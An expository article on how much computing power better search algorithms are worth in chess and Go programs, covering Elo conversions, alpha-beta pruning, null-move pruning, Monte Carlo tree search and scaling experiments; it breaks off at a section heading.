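# Better algorithms versus faster hardware in game-playing AI: what an improved search method is worth in computing power

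## How playing strength and computing power are compared

A program that plays a board game such as chess or Go can get stronger in two ways. It can run on a faster computer, which lets it examine more positions before it has to move, or its developers can give it a better method, which makes better use of each position it examines. For most of the field's history, hardware and methods improved at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

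Games are a good place to compare better algorithms with faster hardware because the results are wins, draws and losses, and programs written decades apart can play each other. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2021) offered prizes for experiments on the question. He picked chess because it has an unusually long record and a clear, consistent measure of performance. Hardware speed and algorithm quality have no common unit, so comparing them means working out how much extra computing power the old method would need to play as well as the new one.

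### How a program chooses a move

The legal moves from a position, the opponent's possible replies, and so on form a tree. Each position the program examines is a node, and each move by one player is a ply. The tree soon grows too large for any computer to search completely, so the program stops before the end of the game and applies an evaluation function, which gives each position it has reached a numerical score. In chess, this function might count each side's pieces and adjust for king safety. Search is the procedure that explores the tree and works back from these scores to choose the program's next move.

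Alpha-beta search, for decades the standard method in chess, looks a set number of plies ahead, scores the positions it reaches and then works backwards, assuming that the program will choose the move with the highest score and the opponent the move with the lowest. It gives the same result as a search of every branch to that depth, but with much less work, because it skips branches that cannot matter. For example, suppose the program has found one move that keeps the game level, and the first reply it tries to a second move wins a knight for the opponent. It can ignore the other replies to the second move, because that move is already worse than the first.

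This approach worked poorly in Go. *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go*, by Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, identifies the main obstacle as the lack of an evaluation function that was both fast and reasonable. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which dates from 2006, avoids the need for one by playing games to the end. The program follows moves down the tree it has stored so far, adds one new position, plays a quick and often partly random continuation (a playout) until somebody wins, and updates the record of wins at every position along the path. On the way down, it favours moves that have won often, with a bonus for moves it has rarely tried, so the tree grows deepest along promising lines. It repeats this process until time runs out, then usually plays the move it has simulated most. The growing tree matters as much as the simulations. Bernd Bruegmann's earlier program Gobble ran random games without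 one and played much worse than the rule-based programs of its day. Later programs replaced the random playout with a neural network's estimate of who is winning, but kept the tree.

### Elo ratings

The Elo scale, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for human players, turns results into numbers. Only the difference between two ratings carries meaning. If one player stands D points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game is

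expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For D = 100, the term 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, and the expected score is 1/1.56, or 0.64. For D = 200 it is 0.76. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. An expected score of 0.75 may stand for 75 wins and 25 losses in a hundred games, or equally for 50 wins and 50 draws.

The formula assumes that odds multiply along a chain of players. Labelle (2016), in *Elo Win Probability Calculator*, gives an example. If A beats B 80 percent of the time and B beats C 80 percent of the time, the odds are 4 to 1 in each pairing, so A should beat C at 16 to 1, or 94.1 percent of the time. A version of the scale based on the normal distribution, apparently Elo's own first choice, gives 95.4 percent.

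In *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, the statistician Arthur Berg compared the Elo formula with about 2.1 million games between strong human players and nearly 100,000 games between chess programs rated above 2,900. The formula was largely accurate, but against much stronger opponents, human underdogs scored somewhat better than it predicts and weaker programs somewhat worse. A gap of many hundred points between an old program and a new one is usually estimated from games against other programs in between, so small errors of this kind can add up.

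Draws also make strong programs harder to compare, because when many games are drawn, even a real improvement may change the score only a little. In Berg's data, programs with equal ratings drew between 46 and 84 percent of their games, and the share rose with strength. Ratings are also comparable only within the pool of players whose games produced them, so a rating of 3,000 on a list of chess programs may not mean the same strength as 3,000 among human players.

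### Go ranks and handicap stones

Go has its own, older scale. Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 7 dan. Professionals have separate dan ranks, which are much closer together in strength. When two amateurs of different rank play, the weaker one can start with handicap stones already on the board, about one for each rank of difference. The number of stones needed to make the game even measures the gap in strength.

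Handicap stones could also be used to measure the strength of Go programs long before the programs could play strong humans evenly. In yearly exhibition matches against young players, many of them training to become professionals, the program Goliath won with a 17-stone handicap in 1991 and Handtalk won with 11 stones in 1997, according to Couëtoux and colleagues.

A handicap of one "stone" is worth only about half a stone, because the weaker player simply moves first and the opponent doesn't get the usual compensation points. The European Go Federation (EGF) rating system sets neighbouring ranks 100 points apart, so it treats a handicap of H stones as closing 100 × (H − 0.5) points of the rating gap. For example, if a player rated 1850 takes five stones from a player rated 2400, the handicap closes 450 points of the 550-point gap, and the weaker player still has only about a 25 percent chance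 of winning.

The value of a stone in Elo points changes with the level of play. Stronger players are more consistent, so the same handicap decides more of their games. In the table that the federation used until it revised its formula in April 2021, a player's chance of beating an opponent one rank higher was 38 percent at the bottom of the list and 19 percent at the top. Under the Elo formula, one rank was therefore worth about 87 points near 20 kyu and about 248 near 7 dan. An improvement of three stones would then be worth roughly 270 Elo points for a weak program and 650 for one just below professional level.

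Other estimates vary even more. Labelle collected values from about 50 Elo points per stone, on a server where the typical player is a middling amateur, to about 300 for professionals, the latter by what Labelle calls a bold extrapolation. The team behind AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat top professionals, used a rule of thumb that a player one stone stronger wins about 75 percent of games, which corresponds to 191 points. Labelle doubts that any single figure can hold at all levels. A conversion from stones to Elo therefore means little unless the program's playing level is also given.

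### The compute multiplier

Let C be the computing power a program uses, and let S(C) be the strength it reaches with that much. The compute multiplier m is the number that satisfies

S_old(m × C) = S_new(C)

The old program needs m times the computing power to play as well as the new one. This definition requires only that the two programs play each other evenly, so it does not depend on Elo or stones. In principle, an experimenter can find m by speeding up the old program until the match is even.

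In practice this can be very expensive, and most published evidence gives a difference in rating instead. To convert it, one needs the Elo per doubling, written e here: the number of points the old program gains when its computing power doubles. A gain of D points then equals D/e doublings, so

m = 2^(D/e)

One way to estimate e is to match a program against a copy of itself with half the computing power. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, put the faster version's chance of winning at roughly 65 percent for Go programs in the middle of the range, which corresponds to a lead of about 108 Elo points.

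The second conversion turns computing power into time. If hardware doubles in speed every T years, it becomes m times faster after log2(m) × T years. That is how long it would take for faster hardware to make up the difference between the old method and the new one.

Suppose a new chess program rates 300 points above an old one on the same computer, and the old program gains 60 points per doubling in speed. The old program needs 300/60 = 5 doublings to catch up, so m = 2^5 = 32. If hardware doubles in speed every two years, five doublings take ten years, so the new method reaches that level of play ten years earlier than faster hardware alone would have. This result depends heavily on e. If the old program gains 100 points per doubling instead, it needs only three doublings, m falls to 8, and the lead shrinks to six years. The calculation also assumes that e is constant from the old program's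 usual speed to one 32 times higher, and only experiments can show whether it is.

Even if e is constant for each program, m need not be a single number. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* illustrates this for AI systems in general with a graph of capability against computing power, with one line for the old software and one for the new. If the lines are parallel, the horizontal distance between them, which is the multiplier, is the same everywhere. If the new line is steeper, the distance grows.

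Suppose the old program gains 50 points per doubling of computing power and the new one gains 60, and the new program leads by 100 points on a small computer. The old program needs two doublings to catch up, so m is 4. On a computer 1,024 times as fast (ten doublings), the lead grows to 200 points even though neither program has changed. The old program now needs four doublings to catch up, so m is 16.

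The measured gain can depend on the level of play at which the programs are compared. In Christiano's hypothetical example, a new program might beat an old one with 1 percent of the old computer's power, which suggests a multiplier of about 100. But the same old program might need 10,000 times the new computer's power to compete with the new program running on the new computer. Developers write software for the computers they have, so the difference between the two figures would reflect adaptation to hardware, the part of software progress that helps only on the larger computers for which the software was designed. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) warns that discussions of AI progress often fail to distinguish the two measures, and that there is little reliable experimental evidence on how much they differ.

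### Three ways to get more computing power

A program can get 32 times the computing power from faster hardware, more money, or more time per move. Hardware speed means what a processor of a given price can do, and it improves over the years whether or not anyone works on chess. Money buys more or better processors today. A program that spends 96 minutes on a move instead of three does 32 times the work on the same machine.

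The number of nodes (positions) a program examines per move is its speed multiplied by its thinking time. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) describes a rating list on which the computer examines 9.2 million nodes a second and has about four seconds per move, which makes 36.8 million nodes a move. The same program at half the speed with twice the time would examine as many nodes and should play about equally well. Against people, however, faster hardware with less time can be an advantage. A contributor to the forum thread *How strong is Alphago (blitz mode)?* noted that a program with six times the hardware and a sixth of the time plays no better than before, but its human opponents, who must also hurry, play worse.

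Buying 32 processors is rarely as good as having one that is 32 times as fast, because the processors have to share the work. Sharing is especially hard in MCTS, since the results of earlier playouts determine where the next one searches. Couëtoux and colleagues describe how machines that each build their own tree duplicate much of each other's work.

The conversion into years counts only progress in chips, with budget and thinking time held fixed. If spending on computers also doubles every two years, total computing power doubles every year, and the ten-year lead in the invented example falls to five. If a history lists all the extra computation behind a famous program under "hardware", it may therefore combine progress in chips with higher spending by a sponsor.

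Nodes and playouts are convenient units of computation for comparing a program with itself at different settings, and Grace calls playouts a very good proxy for computing effort here. They can mislead when comparing two programs, because one may do far more work per node or playout than the other. Processor time on the same machine is then the fairer measure. All these measures cover only test-time compute, the computation a program uses to choose moves during play. Programs that learn from millions of practice games also use training compute beforehand, which a multiplier based only on play leaves out.

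## What the mathematics of search predicts

For most improvements, the only way to measure how much extra computing power the old method would need to match the new one is to play games. Alpha-beta search is an exception because, at a given depth, it reaches the same result as a search of every branch. The two methods therefore play equally well, and the compute multiplier is the ratio between the numbers of positions they examine, which can be calculated from the shape of the tree.

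### Why a cutoff is safe

Suppose a program has three possible moves and the opponent has three replies to each, which makes nine end positions.

| Program's move | Scores after the opponent's three replies |
|---|---|
| A | 5, 6, 8 |
| B | 2, 7, 9 |
| C | 3, 4, 6 |

The program examines all three replies to A and finds that A is worth 5, because the opponent will choose the lowest score. The first reply to B scores 2, so the opponent can hold B to 2 or less. B therefore cannot beat A, whatever the other two replies score, and the program skips them. The first reply to C scores 3, and the program skips the other two for the same reason. It has examined five positions instead of nine and still chooses A.

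How much the program can skip depends on the order in which it tries moves. If it tries B, then C, then A, and takes the replies in each row from right to left, it has to examine all nine replies.

Five is the least that any search could manage here. To prove that A is worth at least 5, the program has to look at every reply to A, which takes three positions. To prove that no move is worth more than 5, it needs one good reply to each of the three moves, which also takes three. One position, the reply to A that scores 5, serves both proofs. The same argument works at any depth. With b moves in every position and a depth of d plies, a full search visits b^d end positions, and alpha-beta with perfect move ordering visits

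b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets mean half of d, rounded up and rounded down. Knuth and Moore (1975), in *An Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning*, established this minimum.

### A multiplier that grows with the computer

Feng-hsiung Hsu, who helped build Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked through an example with 38 moves per position in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007). At 12 plies a full search would visit about 9 × 10^18 end positions. The formula gives 6 × 10^9 for alpha-beta (Hsu's own figure is a rounder 4 × 10^9). The saving is much smaller at lower depths:

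| Depth in plies | Full search | Alpha-beta, perfect ordering | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.1 million | 2,887 | about 720 |
| 8 | 4.3 × 10^12 | 4.2 million | about 1 million |
| 12 | 9.1 × 10^18 | 6.0 × 10^9 | about 1.5 billion |

The multiplier for alpha-beta therefore depends on the size of the search. If alpha-beta examines C positions at an even depth d, with branching factor b, then C is about 2b^(d/2). A full search to the same depth examines b^d positions, or about C²/4, so the multiplier is about C/4. Doubling the computer's speed doubles this multiplier. By contrast, code that only processes each position twice as fast is worth a factor of two on any machine.

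If hardware doubles in speed every two years, alpha-beta's advantage is equivalent to about 19 years of hardware improvement at 4 plies and about 61 years at 12 plies. The second figure is rather artificial, because without alpha-beta nobody would run a full 12-ply search. Programmers would have looked for some other way to shorten it.

Pruning also increases the depth gained from faster hardware. Without pruning, searching one ply deeper takes 38 times the work, so doubling the speed adds 1/log2(38), or 0.19 of a ply. With perfectly ordered alpha-beta, each extra ply multiplies the work by √38, or about 6.2, on average, so doubling the speed adds 0.38 of a ply. It is therefore hard to divide the credit between the algorithm and the hardware, because an alpha-beta program would gain only half as much depth from a faster computer if it searched every branch.

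The 0.38 is an average over pairs of plies. In the formula, going from 11 plies to 12 roughly doubles the work, and going from 12 to 13 multiplies it by more than 19. One good reply is enough to refute a bad move, but to show that the reply is good, the program has to consider every answer to it.

### Finding the best move first

Perfect ordering would require the program to know the best move before searching for it. Lecture notes by Sturtevant (2013) give b^(3d/4) as the number of positions searched with "average ordering". For the 12-ply example that is about 1.7 × 10^14 positions, roughly 27,000 times as many as in the best case, so most of the value of alpha-beta at that depth depends on guessing well which move to try first.

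Programs get these guesses from earlier, shallower searches. In iterative deepening, the program searches to one ply, then starts again and searches to two, then three, and so on until its time runs out. If each search takes six times as long as the one before, all the earlier ones together add only about a fifth to the time taken by the last. The program stores the best move it found for each position in a transposition table, a large block of memory indexed by position. On the next round it tries the stored move first.

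The table also saves work when different move orders lead to the same position (a transposition), which happens often, because the program can look up the earlier result instead of searching again. Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, found that this cut the smallest possible tree for a chess program to about a quarter of its size at a depth of 9 plies. Real searches can therefore examine fewer positions than the minimum given by Knuth and Moore's formula, which assumes that no two branches lead to the same position.

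The table needs enough memory for the size of the search. *Useful data*, published by the developers of the open-source chess program Stockfish, reports that cutting the table from 64 megabytes to 1 lowered the program's rating by about 48 Elo points in games with a minute per side and about 94 in games with four minutes. Faster processors alone would not have given the full benefit of this method.

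Plaat and colleagues measured how close three tournament programs, for chess, checkers and Othello, come to perfect move ordering. Where a cutoff was possible, the first move tried produced it more than 90 to 95 percent of the time in the deeply searched parts of the tree. Near the end positions, where the table doesn't help, the rate fell to about 90 percent, and to 75 percent for the Othello program. They also collected earlier results for four chess programs, whose trees were 1.2 to 2.2 times the minimum size.

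A factor of 2.2 is worth little more than one doubling of hardware. Plaat and colleagues found some further savings, because the usual minimum does not account for some cutoffs taking less search to reach than others. One of their improvements removed 22 percent of the end positions in a 9-ply chess search. But these gains were modest, and by then better move ordering could do little more for chess programs. Making the tree much smaller required methods that may change the answer the search returns.

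### Pruning without a guarantee

Until the mid-1970s, most chess programs used chess knowledge to pick a few plausible moves in each position and ignored the others. They overlooked too many tactics and often lost to programs that searched every move to at least five plies. Null-move pruning, which came into use in the early 1990s, is more reliable because it uses a short search, instead of a fixed rule, to decide what to ignore.

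Suppose a program using null-move pruning reaches a position with eight plies left to search, and the side to move is a queen ahead. If the position is good enough for that side, the opponent will avoid it by choosing a different move earlier, so the program needn't search it any further. To check this with less computation, the program lets the side that is ahead pass and searches the resulting position to a reduced depth. With a reduction of two, it searches five more plies, instead of the seven it would search after an ordinary move. If the side that passed is still doing well enough, the program cuts off the branch, on the assumption that some real move must be at least as good as passing. Otherwise it searches the position normally.

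The assumption fails in zugzwang, where passing would be better than any legal move. Zugzwang is common in endgames with only kings and pawns, so programs switch the method off there. The shortened search can also miss a threat that a full search would find.

In *Verified Null-Move Pruning*, David-Tabibi and Netanyahu (2002) measured how different depth reductions affect both the number of nodes searched and the number of mates missed. On 869 middlegame positions, a search with a reduction of two examined 2.2 times as many nodes as a search with a reduction of three at a depth of 9 plies, and 4.3 times as many at 11 plies. On 434 problems with a forced mate in four moves, the program solved 433 with a reduction of one, 385 with two and 379 with three. Comparing node counts alone would therefore overstate the value of the larger reductions.

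Their own version repaired most of the damage. When the null-move search indicates a cutoff, the program continues searching with the depth reduced by one ply instead of stopping, and uses ordinary null-move pruning below that point. It solved 431 of the problems, and at 11 plies it searched about half as many nodes as the standard version with a reduction of two. Given equal time, it scored 68.5 out of 100 against that version, a lead of about 135 Elo points, though a hundred games leave a wide margin of error.

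Late-move reductions rely on good move ordering. If the best move is usually among the first few, the program can search the later ones less deeply. It usually searches a later move again at full depth only if the shallower search gives a surprisingly good score. Selective extensions instead search forcing lines, such as a series of checks, beyond the normal depth. Deep Blue, which did not use null-move pruning, typically looked 12 plies ahead in all variations and 40 or more in selected ones, according to Hsu.

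No formula gives the size of the tree under these methods, because the size depends on how often each rule applies and how the programmer has tuned it. In the forum thread *Reaching high search depths*, the programmer Niels Abildskov wrote that he had read that late-move reductions could bring the growth per ply below a factor of two, but he had only got it down to about 3.5, even with several other kinds of pruning.

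The growth can still be measured by the effective branching factor, the average number by which the node count multiplies with each extra ply. In *Branching Factor of top engines*, Laskos ran programs from different years on a set of middlegame positions, 30 for most programs and 12 for the oldest. The last column below shows how much depth doubling the speed adds at each branching factor.

| Program or method | Effective branching factor | Plies per doubling |
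|---|---|---|
| Full search, 38 moves (theory) | 38 | 0.19 |
| Alpha-beta, perfect ordering (theory) | 6.2 | 0.38 |
| Crafty 8.11 (about 1995) | 4.11 | 0.49 |
| AnMon 5.10 (about 1999) | 3.01 | 0.63 |
| Shredder 6 (2002) | 2.51 | 0.75 |
| Komodo 8 (2014) | 1.75 | 1.24 |
| Stockfish (November 2014) | 1.56 | 1.56 |

On these figures, a faster computer gave Stockfish in 2014 about three times as many extra plies as it gave Crafty twenty years earlier.

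### Why depth is not strength

When a modern program reports a depth of 30 plies, it has searched some lines further than that and many others much less far. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, gave Stockfish 14 a corrected version of Plaskett's puzzle, a famous endgame study with a forced mate 30 plies deep. Stockfish found the mate only at a reported depth of 37, after 24 minutes. The solution includes a sacrifice that looks bad at first, so the program probably placed it late in its list of moves and searched it less deeply.

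One contributor to the thread with Laskos's measurements objected that it is easy to produce high depths and low branching factors without making a program any stronger. Laskos agreed that some programs with lower factors than Stockfish's were much weaker, and checked the point with matches at equal reported depth. At 8 plies, Komodo 8 scored 55 percent against AnMon over 100 games, using about 17,000 nodes per search to AnMon's 830,000. The two programs ran at similar speeds, so the multiplier at that level of play was around 49. Part of that advantage may have come from judging positions better, since Komodo scored 84 percent when both programs searched just one ply. Better judgment would have made up for some of what its pruning missed.

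Newer versions of Stockfish gain more over older ones as depth increases, as the formula predicts. In a search from the starting position, Stockfish 10 needed about 7 times as many nodes as Stockfish 17 to reach depth 20, 21 times as many to reach depth 30 and 242 times as many to reach depth 40. Matches are better evidence, because a reported ply may not mean the same in both versions. From matches between versions 14 and 17, Stockfish's developers estimated that version 14 needs 6 times as much time to play evenly when version 17 has ten seconds per game plus a tenth of a second per move, and 16 times as much when version 17 has six times longer. They extrapolated the second figure, because the largest time advantage they tested at that speed was a factor of eight, and Stockfish 17 was still ahead. The evaluation function also changed between the two versions, so the matches cannot show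 how much of the growth came from search.

### Why a better evaluation function has no such formula

The positions that a cutoff skips can be counted. A better evaluation function may improve the choice of move while barely changing the search tree, and how often it does so depends on the positions that arise in play.

Stockfish's switch to a neural network in 2020 is a good example. The last version with the handwritten evaluation needed 40.6 million nodes to reach depth 30 from the starting position, and Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, needed 41.4 million, so the search tree was no smaller. Yet in games of about five seconds a side, Stockfish 12 rated about 174 Elo points higher than Stockfish 11, probably mainly because of the network.

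Maharaj and colleagues call the network a search depth multiplier because it learned to predict the score that the old evaluation would give after a moderately deep search. If the prediction were perfect and equal to k extra plies, a search of d plies with the network would match a search of d + k plies without it. With an effective branching factor of 2 and k = 4, the network would be worth a factor of 16 in computing power, or 8 after allowing for its taking about twice as long per position. On this reasoning, the network adds plies instead of multiplying them, and its worth would stay the same on faster machines. But the prediction is not perfect, and k has no single value that anyone could work out in advance.

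The computing power that a search method saves can vary widely even within one puzzle. Maharaj and colleagues tried Plaskett's puzzle on Leela Chess Zero, which combines a much larger neural network than Stockfish's with a form of Monte Carlo tree search. After searching 60 million nodes, Leela had not found the mate that Stockfish found. When both programs were given the first move of the solution, Leela found the rest in 5.5 million nodes, while Stockfish needed about 500 million.

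## One program at different speeds: what a doubling of compute buys

The compute multiplier depends heavily on how many Elo points the old program gains per doubling. Experimenters often measure this by playing the program against a copy of itself with less computing power. Both sides use the same method and knowledge of the game, so any difference in the results comes from the extra computation. Such experiments go back to the 1970s, and most show that each doubling adds less than the one before.

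### Belle

In the late 1970s Ken Thompson tried this with the chess machine Belle, varying the search depth instead of the thinking time. In one experiment, copies of Belle whose search depths differed by one ply played twenty-game matches, from three plies against four up to eight against nine. In a second, copies that searched from four to nine plies each played twenty games against every other copy.

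The four-ply copy scored 16 out of 20 against the three-ply copy, a lead of 241 Elo points. The five-ply copy scored 14.5 against the four-ply copy, a lead of 168 points. Twenty games are too few to measure such leads precisely, since a true lead of 100 or 400 points could plausibly produce a score of 16. Taking the results together, Grace puts the gain at around 200 points per ply between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, and less above that. The best chess programs of 1980 were rated about 2,000.

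A common estimate at the time was that searching one ply deeper required six times the speed, or about 2.6 doublings. At that rate, 200 points per ply comes to 77 points per doubling. Another rule of thumb gave 100 points per doubling, or about 250 per ply. Neither per-ply figure applies to modern programs, which prune much more heavily.

### Houdini 3

Later experimenters counted nodes instead of plies and played far more games. In *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)* (2013), Laskos tested Houdini 3, one of the strongest chess programs of the day, at twelve successive doublings. The number of games per doubling ranged from 5,000 at the lowest speeds to 1,000 at the highest. The table gives half of the results. Its last two columns are calculated from Laskos's counts of wins, losses and draws.

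| Nodes per move | Elo gain | Games drawn | Elo gain, leaving out draws | Multiplier for a 100-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 | 16% | 416 | 1.26 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 208 | 27% | 329 | 1.40 |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 136 | 43% | 268 | 1.67 |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 115 | 51% | 274 | 1.83 |
| 2 to 4 million | 79 | 61% | 223 | 2.41 |
| 4 to 8 million | 78 | 64% | 247 | 2.43 |

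Suppose a new method gains 100 points over Houdini 3. If a doubling of computing power adds 303 points, Houdini needs a third of a doubling, or 1.26 times the computing power, to catch up. If a doubling adds 79 points, it needs 2.4 times as much. Stockfish 8 gained only about 14 points from a doubling in one 100-game test on a modern computer. At that rate, gaining 100 points would take just over seven doublings, or about 140 times the computing power.

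Even this calculation assumes that every further doubling is worth as much as the last one measured. Laskos's rule of thumb for Houdini 3 is that going from N nodes per move to 2N gains about

18,100 / (ln N)²

points. At 4 million nodes this gives 78 points, and the next doublings give 71, 66 and 60. A gain of 400 points would be worth 35 times the computing power if every doubling brought 78 points, but about 80 times if the gains shrink as the formula predicts. Conversions that use a constant Elo per doubling therefore understate the multiplier for large gains.

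Laskos also estimated how much a doubling of compute would add at the time limits rating lists use. On one processor core, it would add about 70 points when the program has 4 minutes for 40 moves, 55 when it has 40 minutes and 45 when it has two hours. If the program had a week, a doubling would still add about 25.

### How draws shrink the gain

Part of this decline comes from draws, which pull every score towards one half. Suppose the faster copy wins four out of every five games that aren't drawn. With no draws, it scores 80 percent, a lead of 241 points. If 64 percent of the games are draws, it scores 60.8 percent, a lead of 76 points, although it still wins four times as often as it loses.

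Houdini's gain per doubling falls by three quarters over the whole range when draws are counted, and by about two fifths when they are left out. Draws explain most of the decline for Gaviota, a weaker chess program. In *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, Hair ran Gaviota at settings from 2,000 to 128,000 nodes per move, each time against a copy with twice as many. The gain fell from 194 Elo points to 124 with draws included, but only from 265 to 245 without them.

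Draws shrink the gain from a new method as well as the gain from extra computing power, so the rising multipliers in the Houdini table are not only an effect of scoring. If 60 percent of games are draws, a program that gains 100 points has improved more than one that gains 100 points where draws are rare. The safest way to calculate a multiplier is to measure both gains at the same speed, with the same openings and opponents, so that draws affect both.

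Another remedy is to start games from positions that already favour one side, so that a small error more often decides the result. Stockfish's developers use such openings in many of their tests, but newer versions still gain less from extra time than older ones. In very short games, a 20 percent difference in thinking time was worth about 38 points to Stockfish 7 and about 25 to Stockfish 15.

### Five versions of Stockfish

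The value of a doubling also depends on the program. In *The future of computer chess*, Kominek (2025) ran five versions of Stockfish at successive doublings of nodes per move, in games that started from a selection of shuffled opening positions. The largest gain from a single doubling was 100 points for version 1.31, 119 for version 2.11, 150 for version 5, 229 for version 11 and 319 for version 16.

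Version 16 made its largest gain at very low node counts. Each program's curve of strength against computing power is roughly S-shaped, steep in the middle and flat at the top, and the curves of newer versions rise at much lower computing power. On a fast computer, a new version can therefore gain less from a doubling than an old one does, even though its curve is steeper at its steepest point. Kominek suggests that experimenters in Belle's time, who could search only eight or nine plies deep, were measuring the nearly straight middle part of the curve.

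In the same discussion, Larry Kaufman, a developer of the chess program Komodo, had suggested that doubling a program's speed might roughly double its odds of winning, which would make every doubling worth about 120 points. Kominek's curves and the Houdini results both rule out a constant gain per doubling.

Kominek also used the curves to compare hardware with software. If computers double in speed every two years, going from 65,000 nodes per move to 67 million takes about 20 years. In Kominek's reading, replacing the oldest Stockfish with version 16 at 65,000 nodes gained much more than that extra speed alone. Comparing versions at equal node counts favours the newer ones somewhat if they do more work per node, but Kominek estimates that work per node changed by only about a factor of two. A harder problem is that, as Kominek points out, Stockfish's developers build and test it on what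 amounts to a supercomputer, so a version that plays well on a phone gets some of its strength from much larger machines.

### Go programs

Draws do not complicate the results in Go, because the compensation for moving second normally includes half a point. In *PACHI*, Baudiš and Gailly (2012) increased the playouts per move of their MCTS program, Pachi, from about 16,000 to 8 million, or nine doublings. At each setting, Pachi played 5,000 games against Fuego, another MCTS program, which stayed at a fixed strength.

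In the middle of the range, where the two programs had equal time and hardware, a doubling added about 100 Elo points. At the top it added about 50, with no sign of a plateau. The tests stopped at 8 million because each game already took more than nine hours. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, gave similar figures in the forum thread *Go questions*. In games between programs, he wrote, a doubling added about 100 points on the full 19×19 board and 70 on the small 9×9 board.

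Don Dailey's 2008 study on the small Go board compared MoGo, one of the best programs of its time, with the much weaker FatMan over many doublings of computing power. Both gained about 100 rating points per doubling, and less as they got faster. Forum users later copied some of MoGo's ratings into the thread *Computer are strong?!*. MoGo rose from 2,469 to 2,959 as its playouts per move increased from about 65,000 to 4 million, an average of 82 points per doubling over six doublings.

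According to Grace, MoGo with 64 playouts per move was about as strong as FatMan with 1,024, which suggests a compute multiplier of 16. But this is a ratio of playouts, and Grace does not report how long they took. Choosing sensible moves during a playout takes longer than choosing random ones. When Baudiš and Gailly gave Pachi and Fuego about the same time per move, Pachi completed 250,000 playouts and Fuego 550,000, though Fuego's count included results kept from earlier moves. If a MoGo playout took twice as long as a FatMan playout, the multiplier in computing time would be 8. The figure of 16 also applies only to very weak play, since either program would use far more than 64 playouts per move in a serious game.

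### Self-play exaggerates the gain

A program gains more from extra computing power when it plays a copy of itself than when it plays an unrelated program. When Baudiš and Gailly gave Pachi two processor cores instead of one, it gained 380 points against its one-core copy but only 150 against Fuego. This is probably because two copies make the same kinds of mistakes. The slower copy rarely exploits a mistake that it would also make, while an unrelated opponent may do so at any speed.

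Dailey checked MoGo's ratings for this effect in a message that McIntyre (2008) forwarded under the title *Is Rémi correct?*. In the main study MoGo had played many games against other versions of itself, so Dailey ran a new test against only GNU Go, an older program that does not use MCTS. Over nine doublings MoGo gained 1,782 points in the main study (198 per doubling) and 1,315 against GNU Go (146 per doubling). The comparison is rough because Dailey had used a slightly different setting of GNU Go, and because MoGo was winning 95 percent of its games at the top level, so a few different results could have changed its rating a lot.

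Coulom found that an improvement usually gained about half as many points against GNU Go as against another Monte Carlo program, and perhaps even fewer against people. Some changes that gained Crazy Stone 100 points against other programs made almost no difference to its results against human players online.

If we measure a doubling of computing power in self-play but a new method against another program, we will underestimate how much computing power the method is worth. Suppose a new method improves Pachi by 150 points against Fuego. A doubling gained Pachi 380 points in self-play, which would make the method worth 0.4 of a doubling, or 1.3 times the computing power. But a doubling gained Pachi only 150 points against Fuego, so measured against the same opponent, the method is worth a full doubling.

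Chess programs also show diminishing gains from extra time against unrelated opponents. Laskos, in *Elo points gain from doubling time*, played Komodo 5 at four speeds against Houdini 3, which always had one second per move. Komodo gained 107 Elo points when its time per move rose from half a second to one second, 93 when it rose from one second to two, and 81 when it rose from two seconds to four.

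### How many doublings a handicap stone is worth

Progress in Go is often measured in handicap stones, which have to be converted into doublings of compute to be compared with hardware. The conversion usually goes through Elo, and the result depends heavily on how many Elo points a stone is worth. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, equates one amateur dan on the online server KGS with roughly 230 Elo points, or a 79 percent chance of winning. Coulom gives the same figure for players around 5 dan. The figure is closer to 100 points for weak amateurs, and Baudiš and Gailly measured only about 70 when the programs Pachi and Fuego played with handicaps.

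| Elo points per stone | One stone, at 100 points per doubling | Three stones, at 100 points per doubling | Three stones, at 50 points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1.6 times | 4.3 times | 18 times |
| 100 | 2 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| 230 | 4.9 times | 119 times | 14,000 times |

A three-stone improvement could thus be worth anywhere from 4 to 14,000 times the computing power. Much of that range comes from combining figures for different kinds of games. The 230 points apply to games between people of neighbouring ranks, while the 100 points per doubling apply to games between programs. Pachi's 70 points per stone and 100 points per doubling both come from games against Fuego, so they can be combined to give 0.7 of a doubling per stone.

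Other direct comparisons give somewhat higher figures. In early tests with MoGo giving handicap stones to GNU Go, a doubling was worth a little less than one stone. In *The scaling of Deep Learning MCTS Go engines*, Laskos played a later, neural-network version of Crazy Stone against itself, giving one copy ten seconds per move and the other five. On a phone, where the program played at about 3 dan, the copy with more time won 58 of 80 games, a lead of 168 Elo points. On a PC, at about 6 dan, it won 56 of 80, a lead of 147 points. Laskos used the European Go Federation's ratings to convert these gains into 0.87 and 0.63 of a rank. At those rates, gaining one rank would take 1.15 doublings (2.2 times the computing power) at the lower level and 1.6 doublings (3 times) at the higher one.

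With only 80 games in each match, the difference between 168 and 147 points could easily be chance. The compute needed to gain a rank rises mainly because, in the federation's table, one rank is worth more Elo points among stronger players. Both matches were also self-play, so they probably understate the compute needed.

Results against people suggest that a given improvement in play takes more doublings. On KGS, Pachi held a rank of 1 dan on a PC with eight threads (parallel streams of work) and 3 dan on a cluster of 64 machines with 22 threads each. The cluster had 176 times as many threads, or about 7.5 doublings, and gained two ranks. But a cluster uses its processors much less efficiently than a single machine does, so making the PC 176 times as fast would probably have gained more.

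### When extra computing power means extra processors

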